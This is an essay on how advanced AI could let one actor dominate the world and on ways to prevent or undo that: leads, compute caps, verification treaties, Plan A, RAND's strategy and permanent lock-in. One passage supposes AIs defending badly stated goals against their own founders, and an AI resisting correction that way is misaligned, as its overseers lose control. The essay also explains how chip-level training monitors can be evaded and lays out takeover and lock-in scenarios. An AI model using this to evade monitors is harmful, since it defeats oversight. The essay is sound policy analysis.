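Rafferty (2021) describes a route to dominance that needs no gain in intelligence. Dictators often fall because people hide their opposition until they can act together. Implants that read thoughts would expose even careful opponents, including officials inside the regime. Implants that stimulate the brain could then punish a disloyal thought as it occurred, create affection for the ruler or make anger at him impossible. They could also make a captured rebel lead the police to his friends.

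This would protect the regime from its own people, and nuclear weapons would protect it from invasion. Rafferty concludes that such dictatorships would almost never fall. Democracies would still occasionally collapse, and those that did could not recover, so every country might eventually become totalitarian. But these would be separate tyrannies, because each ruler's nuclear weapons would keep the others from conquering him. Implants alone would therefore not produce a single ruler of the world, though they could help someone who had already won by other means stay in power.

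Rafferty's argument assumes implants in practically all citizens. Suppose a surgical robot treats ten people a day for 300 days a year. Implanting 1.4 billion people within ten years would take about 47,000 robots, along with surgeons, hospitals and police to bring in the unwilling. Most people would have years of warning. Rafferty expects consumers to adopt the devices voluntarily first, which would remove much of this difficulty, but voluntary adoption requires cheap devices that healthy people want and that read and write brain signals far better than today's.

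A ruler might not need to implant everyone, though. Many coups come from officers, ministers and security chiefs, and 34 such robots could implant 100,000 people in a year. Controlling that group could make a palace revolt very unlikely, and the ruler could use ordinary surveillance to control the public. The ruler would still have to trust the engineers who ran the system, at least until they had implants themselves, and whoever wrote the software could end up holding the real power.

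Reading political thoughts is also much harder than reading an attempt to move a hand. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes an experiment in which a brain scanner recovered the gist of language that people heard or imagined, but they could disrupt the decoding by thinking about something else. Better devices might overcome that, but people might also learn to express the same thoughts in ways the software missed. Even one false alarm per person per year would mean almost four million a day in a country of 1.4 billion. People can't learn what to avoid if they are punished at random, which would matter even to a dictator who didn't care about punishing the innocent.

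Stimulation is closer to existing medicine, since doctors already use it to treat depression in some patients by altering activity in circuits linked to mood. Stimulation that makes someone passive or miserable may therefore come long before stimulation that makes him love a particular leader. A ruler with capable AI and obedient robots might never need implants, because he could already watch people's messages and movements and dispense with disloyal officials.

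### Musk's case for sharing the technology

Musk founded Neuralink partly to prevent domination. Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future (G-Rated Version)* explains his reasoning. He worries that a superintelligent AI separate from people might act against them, and that a few people who controlled it might dominate the rest. If AI were instead an extension of everyone's mind, he argues, it would serve many people with different aims, and they could combine against anyone who misused it. He considers typing and speech too slow for such a close connection.

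The bandwidth argument counts against this plan as much as against enhanced strategists. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk promises human-to-human telepathy. Don’t believe it* quotes Shaun Patel, a neurosurgery researcher who is enthusiastic about enhancement but sees many separate scientific problems. He thinks any company will first have to treat a disease. The pivotal trials are only now beginning. If the AI Futures Project is roughly right about 2027, AI will surpass the best human researchers long before most people could have an implant.

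Giving everyone a brain-computer interface also wouldn't guarantee that power is shared. Suppose a company lets each customer run one copy of its best AI and runs ten million copies itself. Connecting customers' brains to their single copies would hardly reduce the company's advantage. To compete, customers would need comparable models, enough computing power and control over the software in their heads. The models and computing power would be in data centres, which people can already reach from a laptop. Musk controls both Neuralink and an AI company, so under his plan many users might depend on him for both the AI and the connection to it.

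*BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* accepts Musk's premise that people will have to merge with AI to keep up, but it expects a slow takeoff with many competing systems and considers a single dominant actor unlikely. It also concedes that people who don't merge would compete with enhanced people instead of independent AIs, which would make very little difference to them in the long run.

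## What could prevent one actor's dominance, or undo it?

The winner-take-all claim fails if any one of its five premises fails, so there are several ways to prevent dominance. People can keep leads small, slow the feedback that makes a lead grow, or divide power inside a state so that nobody can turn a lead in AI into personal rule. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and other forms of deterrence help rivals stop a leader before it dominates. Promises to share the gains don't change the premises, but they make coming second less bad, so everyone has less reason to hurry.

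### Keeping leads small

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets followers run the model, study it and build on it. Nobody can take away their access afterwards, even if the model turns out to help people make biological weapons. Open weights equalise only the software, so a country with ten times as many chips as another can still run ten times as many copies of the same model. A company can also publish last year's model while using a much better one for its own research.

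Shared access would narrow that last gap. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said he wished AI companies would automate their own jobs last. His group wants to limit how much better a company's internal models can be than the ones it sells. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an otherwise critical review of the group's plans, supports this idea because it would help the public understand AI and share in its benefits. However, hackers would get better models sooner, and rivals could distill them. A company could also obey the rule and still dominate by giving its own staff far more computing power than any customer can buy.

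Several governments could build AGI in a joint project, so that none of them could get ahead of the others. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) tentatively favours a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If votes were proportional to population, a country could seize control by creating digital citizens.

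Countries that build AGI together in a joint project avoid racing each other by creating one very powerful actor. Forethought's note argues that if AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project could become a world government without anyone planning it, because its board would decide what the AI obeys. Countries outside the project might steal the AI's weights or attack first. The note therefore recommends giving these countries large benefits and credible assurances that the project won't violate their sovereignty.

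### Slowing the feedback loop

Governments could limit either the computing power that companies use for AI research or how much of that research they automate. Computing power would be easier to check because inspectors can count chips, whereas checking automation would require them to judge whether a person or an AI really made each decision.

Kokotajlo would like companies to be required to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. Suppose a company now uses 60% for research, so the rule cuts its research computing to a third. In Cotra's square-root model, if people do all the research, output falls to √(1/3), or 58%, of its previous level. If AI does it all, the company loses two thirds of its researchers as well as two thirds of its experiments, and output falls to 33%. The limit slows research most when the feedback loop is strongest. But it would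 also delay useful discoveries, and the company could partly escape it by finding more efficient algorithms.

Each side would also need to know that the other was obeying. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a coil that measures the current flowing into an AI chip. A statistical model learned the patterns of current when the chip is idle or serving users, and raised an alarm when the current deviated from them. It detected all 188 episodes in which the operator hid forbidden training among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

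The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need to combine the signals or tolerate a longer delay. A worse problem arises if the operator secretly runs training while the model is learning what permitted work looks like, because the monitor can then miss hidden training later without any sign that something is wrong.

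David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that verification tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to stop training today would probably require countries to shut down their data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let them turn the data centres back on. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. Countries might therefore be able to check how their rivals train AI but not how those rivals' drones use it.

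### Dividing power inside a state

A government could require several people's approval before anyone uses its strongest AI without the normal safeguards. Suppose five officials hold keys, and each has an independent 10% chance of joining a plot. If any three keys are enough, the plotters succeed 0.9% of the time. If all five are needed, they succeed only 0.001% of the time, but any one official can then block a legitimate use. If each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, a legitimate use is blocked 41% of the time. The protection is much weaker if a president can dismiss all five officials.

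Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's report on AI-enabled coups also recommends AI that refuses to help anyone seize power illegally. This would replace the soldier's duty to refuse an unlawful order. Developers would have to prevent anyone from training the refusal out, and test each model for hidden loyalties. But someone could still become dictator lawfully. In March 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it, and an AI that simply followed the law might have obeyed him from then on.

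Outsiders can't check any of this without knowing what a company uses internally. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how a California law, SB 53, lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then verify. The law also requires large developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

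The federal government relies on voluntary commitments. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors and form internal monitoring teams by 31 December 2026. They also promised minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The commitments set no date for the auditors to finish, and an audit of model safety may not cover who inside a company can give the model secret instructions.

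### Promises to share the gains

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Tan suggest that such promises could help a great deal if people believed them.

If the leading state promised to share its gains after winning, no court could enforce that promise the way courts enforce a company's contracts. Transfers before the race ends are more credible. The leader could give other countries shares in its companies, or build data centres on their territory that they could seize if it broke its word. This is expensive, and it also gives rivals some of what they need to compete.

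### Plan A, step by step

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, combines several of these methods in a scenario called Plan A. Kokotajlo and his five co-authors present it as a recommendation and not as a forecast. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the main steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. In 2029 the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
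2. They locate existing chips from customer records and by looking for large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips into licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can inspect the other's work.
4. Companies keep training models, but under a shared ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same time.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend.
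6. Around 2040, if they are very confident in the solution, they go on to superintelligence.

Each side could check where the chips are, where new ones go and whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations would have some protection. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

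The publication rule keeps leads small. Kokotajlo concluded in 2021 that a lead in time is hard to keep when most research is public. Plan A would make nearly all of it public, so dozens of companies in several countries would catch up with the frontier. The plan also limits economic leads. In Alexander's example, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. Countries would therefore agree to cap growth at one doubling a year.

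### What happens if one side cheats

A country could hide some chips and train a military AI on them. The plan considers a covert project with the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In its scenario, there are about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, and roughly half do AI research, so the open projects would together have about 200 times as much computing power for research. By the plan's calculations, the covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is one reason the plan aims to finish by about 2040.

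But the covert project could read everyone else's published research. The plan is meant to limit this by steering companies towards progress that comes from more computing power, which a hidden project can't copy. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, so controlling data centres won't be enough. Another replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Nobody has good evidence about algorithms that don't exist yet, but if the first commenter is right, publishing everything is the worst feature of the plan.

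A country could also leave the deal openly. By then the world would have perhaps 10 to 100 times as many chips as when the deal began, so a new race would be faster than the one the deal had prevented. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which countries build their new data centres where the other side can destroy them. If the deal collapses, both sides would then return to roughly the computing power they had when it began.

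*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this threat lacks a clear trigger. Critics say the same of MAIM. A country whose economy depended less on AI might gain by destroying everyone's chips. The review also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AI learn on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated adding more structure and would welcome a better idea, but that even muddling through with open research would be an improvement.

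Another objection concerns surveillance. According to the review, the plan allows up to 100 billion H100-equivalents with no guarantee that companies won't store users' conversations, and provides that guarantee for only 100,000, or one for every million without it. The author who replied thinks the plan would still work with a much larger protected share, and without its ban on new advanced open-weight models. Alexander, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, rejects the comparison with a "global panopticon" because the aim is for both countries to know where the chips are. This is a good defence of counting chips, but a weaker defence of equipment that could read what people ask their AI.

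Both governments would also have to want the deal. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would not accept a deal that gave Chinese companies time and research to catch up, while Beijing would see one that preserved an American lead as containment. *AI 2040* puts the chance that something like its plan happens at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow Chinese developers too, because they rely so much on American progress.

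### RAND's Freedom of Action

RAND published a more cautious strategy in September 2026. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarises it in *Import AI 473* as spending money now to keep many options open. RAND's researchers list seven strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China, a global moratorium and building settlements that could survive a disaster. The best choice depends on facts that nobody knows yet, including how close the danger is, whether countries can restrain themselves and whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible.

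| | Plan A | Freedom of Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Avoid loss of control and a concentration of power | Secure American advantage and human survival "with agency" |
| China | A partner in a verified deal | A partner or an opponent, depending on what the United States learns |
| Verification | Install it and enforce limits | Develop it in case an agreement becomes possible |
| A decisive lead | Treat it as a real danger and prevent it | Prepare for a world where it is possible and one where it isn't |
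| Likeliest way to fail | No deal, or one that collapses | The government waits too long to choose |

Keeping options open costs little compared with the loss it could prevent, provided the government will use them. Suppose verification tools cost 1 unit to develop, there is a 10% chance that the danger is close, and if it is, a treaty would avoid a loss of 100 units. The tools are worth developing if the government would then have more than a 10% chance of using them in time. If AI research speeds up as much as the AI Futures Project now expects, the government might have only months between clear evidence of danger and the last chance to respond. RAND's plan also shares a weakness with MAIM, since Beijing may find it hard to tell preparations for an agreement from preparations to win.

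The rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, similarly aims to preserve decision-makers' options. Clark thinks current American policy is closest to the strategy RAND calls acceleration, which relies on markets and competition to make AI safe. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

### Export controls

The United States began restricting China's access to chip-making equipment in 2019 and to advanced AI chips in 2022. These controls make China less likely to dominate and the United States more likely to. The United States has nine times as much computing power as China, or 90% of the two countries' total. If looser controls let China triple its computing power relative to America's, the American share would fall to 75%. People who fear a Chinese government with superintelligence see a strong case for controls, but anyone who fears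 domination by a single winner also has to consider what the American government or an American company would do with such a lead.

Chip controls may also concentrate power in a few companies. If the Chinese developers of open-weight models ran out of chips, other countries would lose their main alternative to the few American suppliers of closed models, which would then have more leverage over their customers.

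The controls' effect on a possible agreement is just as uncertain. One of Plan A's authors argues that whoever is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so controls could make China more willing to negotiate. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China will see itself as falling behind, because it leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies that an AI economy needs. Controls also encourage smuggling and a separate Chinese chip industry, and both would leave more chips missing from the records inspectors would use to find them. The AI Futures Project's wish list calls for "enforcing or repealing" the controls, which makes sense if controls that companies can easily evade are the worst policy.

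### Antitrust law and politics in autumn 2026

The simplest way for American companies to slow a race between them would be to agree to slow down, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Safety is a weak defense for such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. A company can slow down on its own, and Congress can order all of them to, but a private agreement could expose them to lawsuits for three times the damage they cause.

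Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public statements in favour of slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Public statements alone are weak evidence of a secret deal, but the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from talking to one another.

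The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, because a licence to coordinate on safety could also help a few companies keep out newcomers. Guidance could let companies share test results and reports of dangerous incidents while still forbidding them to agree on prices. Guidance would be less useful for a joint slowdown, which restricts output by design.

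An agreement between governments would avoid this legal problem. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. The full title, which continues "Don't count them out either", suggests that a slowdown is possible but should not be relied on.

### What ended earlier hegemonies

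If prevention fails, the winner still has to keep its power, and no hegemon has managed that forever.

| Cause of decline | Example | What advanced AI might change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion | Germany and the United States adopted British industrial methods and caught up | The winner could control chips and sabotage rivals, but software is easier to copy than a steelworks |
| Overextension | Spain's Habsburg kings repeatedly defaulted on their debts while fighting across Europe | Robots could make occupation much cheaper |
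| Succession | Alexander the Great's generals divided his empire after his death in 323 BC | An AI doesn't age, though a human ruler does |
| Revolt | Enslaved people in Haiti rose up in 1791 and had defeated France by 1804 | Surveillance could expose organisers early |
| Defecting soldiers | The Petrograd garrison joined the protesters in 1917 and the tsar abdicated within days | Obedient machines could replace the soldiers |

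Foreign armies have ended many regimes, including Nazi Germany after 12 years, but a single power that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Of the other threats to its rule, AI would most clearly remove the risk that soldiers defect. AI would do least to stop the technology from spreading to others, unless the ruling power monitored every large computer on Earth. So the best time to stop a bid for dominance is while the leader still depends on human soldiers, foreign suppliers and data centres that others can reach.

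### Rule that never ends

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Lock-in means that something, such as one group's rule, can't be changed for a very long time. Written constitutions haven't preserved goals this way because each generation interprets the words differently. A digital institution could store the text along with AIs that understand what its founders meant, and later AIs could consult the stored AIs whenever a new question came up.

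Stored data decays, but computers can compare copies and repair them. Suppose an institution keeps nine copies of its goals, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption in a year, and restores any damaged copy from the majority every January. It loses the original only if at least five copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is about

126 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁴ ≈ 1 in 80 million.

Storing more copies in more places would further reduce the risk of loss. AI police, judges and soldiers could then enforce the goals, and the institution could check each new AI against the originals before giving it any power. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution could last if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself, though they don't claim that this will happen. A single winner could set one up without anyone else's agreement.

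William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, adds other mechanisms in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The title refers to the possibility that events this century will determine which of several very different futures people get, with effects that never fade. Rulers might stop ageing, or design successors who share their values. Technology might also approach its limits, so that new inventions no longer upset the balance of power as gunpowder and the printing press did. The same mechanisms could let several powers, rather than one dictator, divide the world between them permanently.

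### What could still break it

Even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has even odds of lasting 69 years. To have even odds of lasting 10,000 years, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.007%. No government has shown a risk close to that low, but none has had soldiers that never defect or leaders that never die, so history is weak evidence about whether an AI-based regime could achieve it.

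A coalition that has defeated everyone else might still split. Its members could fight over the spoils, and copies of one AI could come into conflict if different members give them different orders. A founder could prevent conflict between copies by making them all answer to the same final authority, but then one person or system would hold all the power, and its errors would affect everything. Distance would also make an empire in space harder to control. A colony ten light years away would wait 20 years for an answer from the capital, although colonists with the same stored goals as the capital might not need to ask.

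The nine copies protect goals only from random damage. If the founders described their goals badly, all nine would preserve the mistake, and the AIs might defend it against the founders, in which case the AIs would rule instead. A flaw in the software that every copy runs, or an attack that exploits it, could also make all nine fail on the same day.

Unforeseen shocks are the hardest to judge. An engineered disease, a new kind of weapon or a discovery that makes existing defences useless could bring down a regime that had planned for everything it knew about. But a superintelligent regime would be much better than any past government at foreseeing shocks, and it would need to survive only until it had spread backups widely enough.

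Forethought's note suggests that members govern a joint AGI project under a temporary agreement, with a binding duty to renegotiate it after a fixed number of years. The countries that founded the satellite organisation Intelsat did this in 1964 and agreed on permanent terms in 1971. Intelsat's founders could still refuse to cooperate if the talks went badly. Members of an AGI project might lose that power before the deadline, unless they had trained the AI to stop obeying the old board when its mandate expired.
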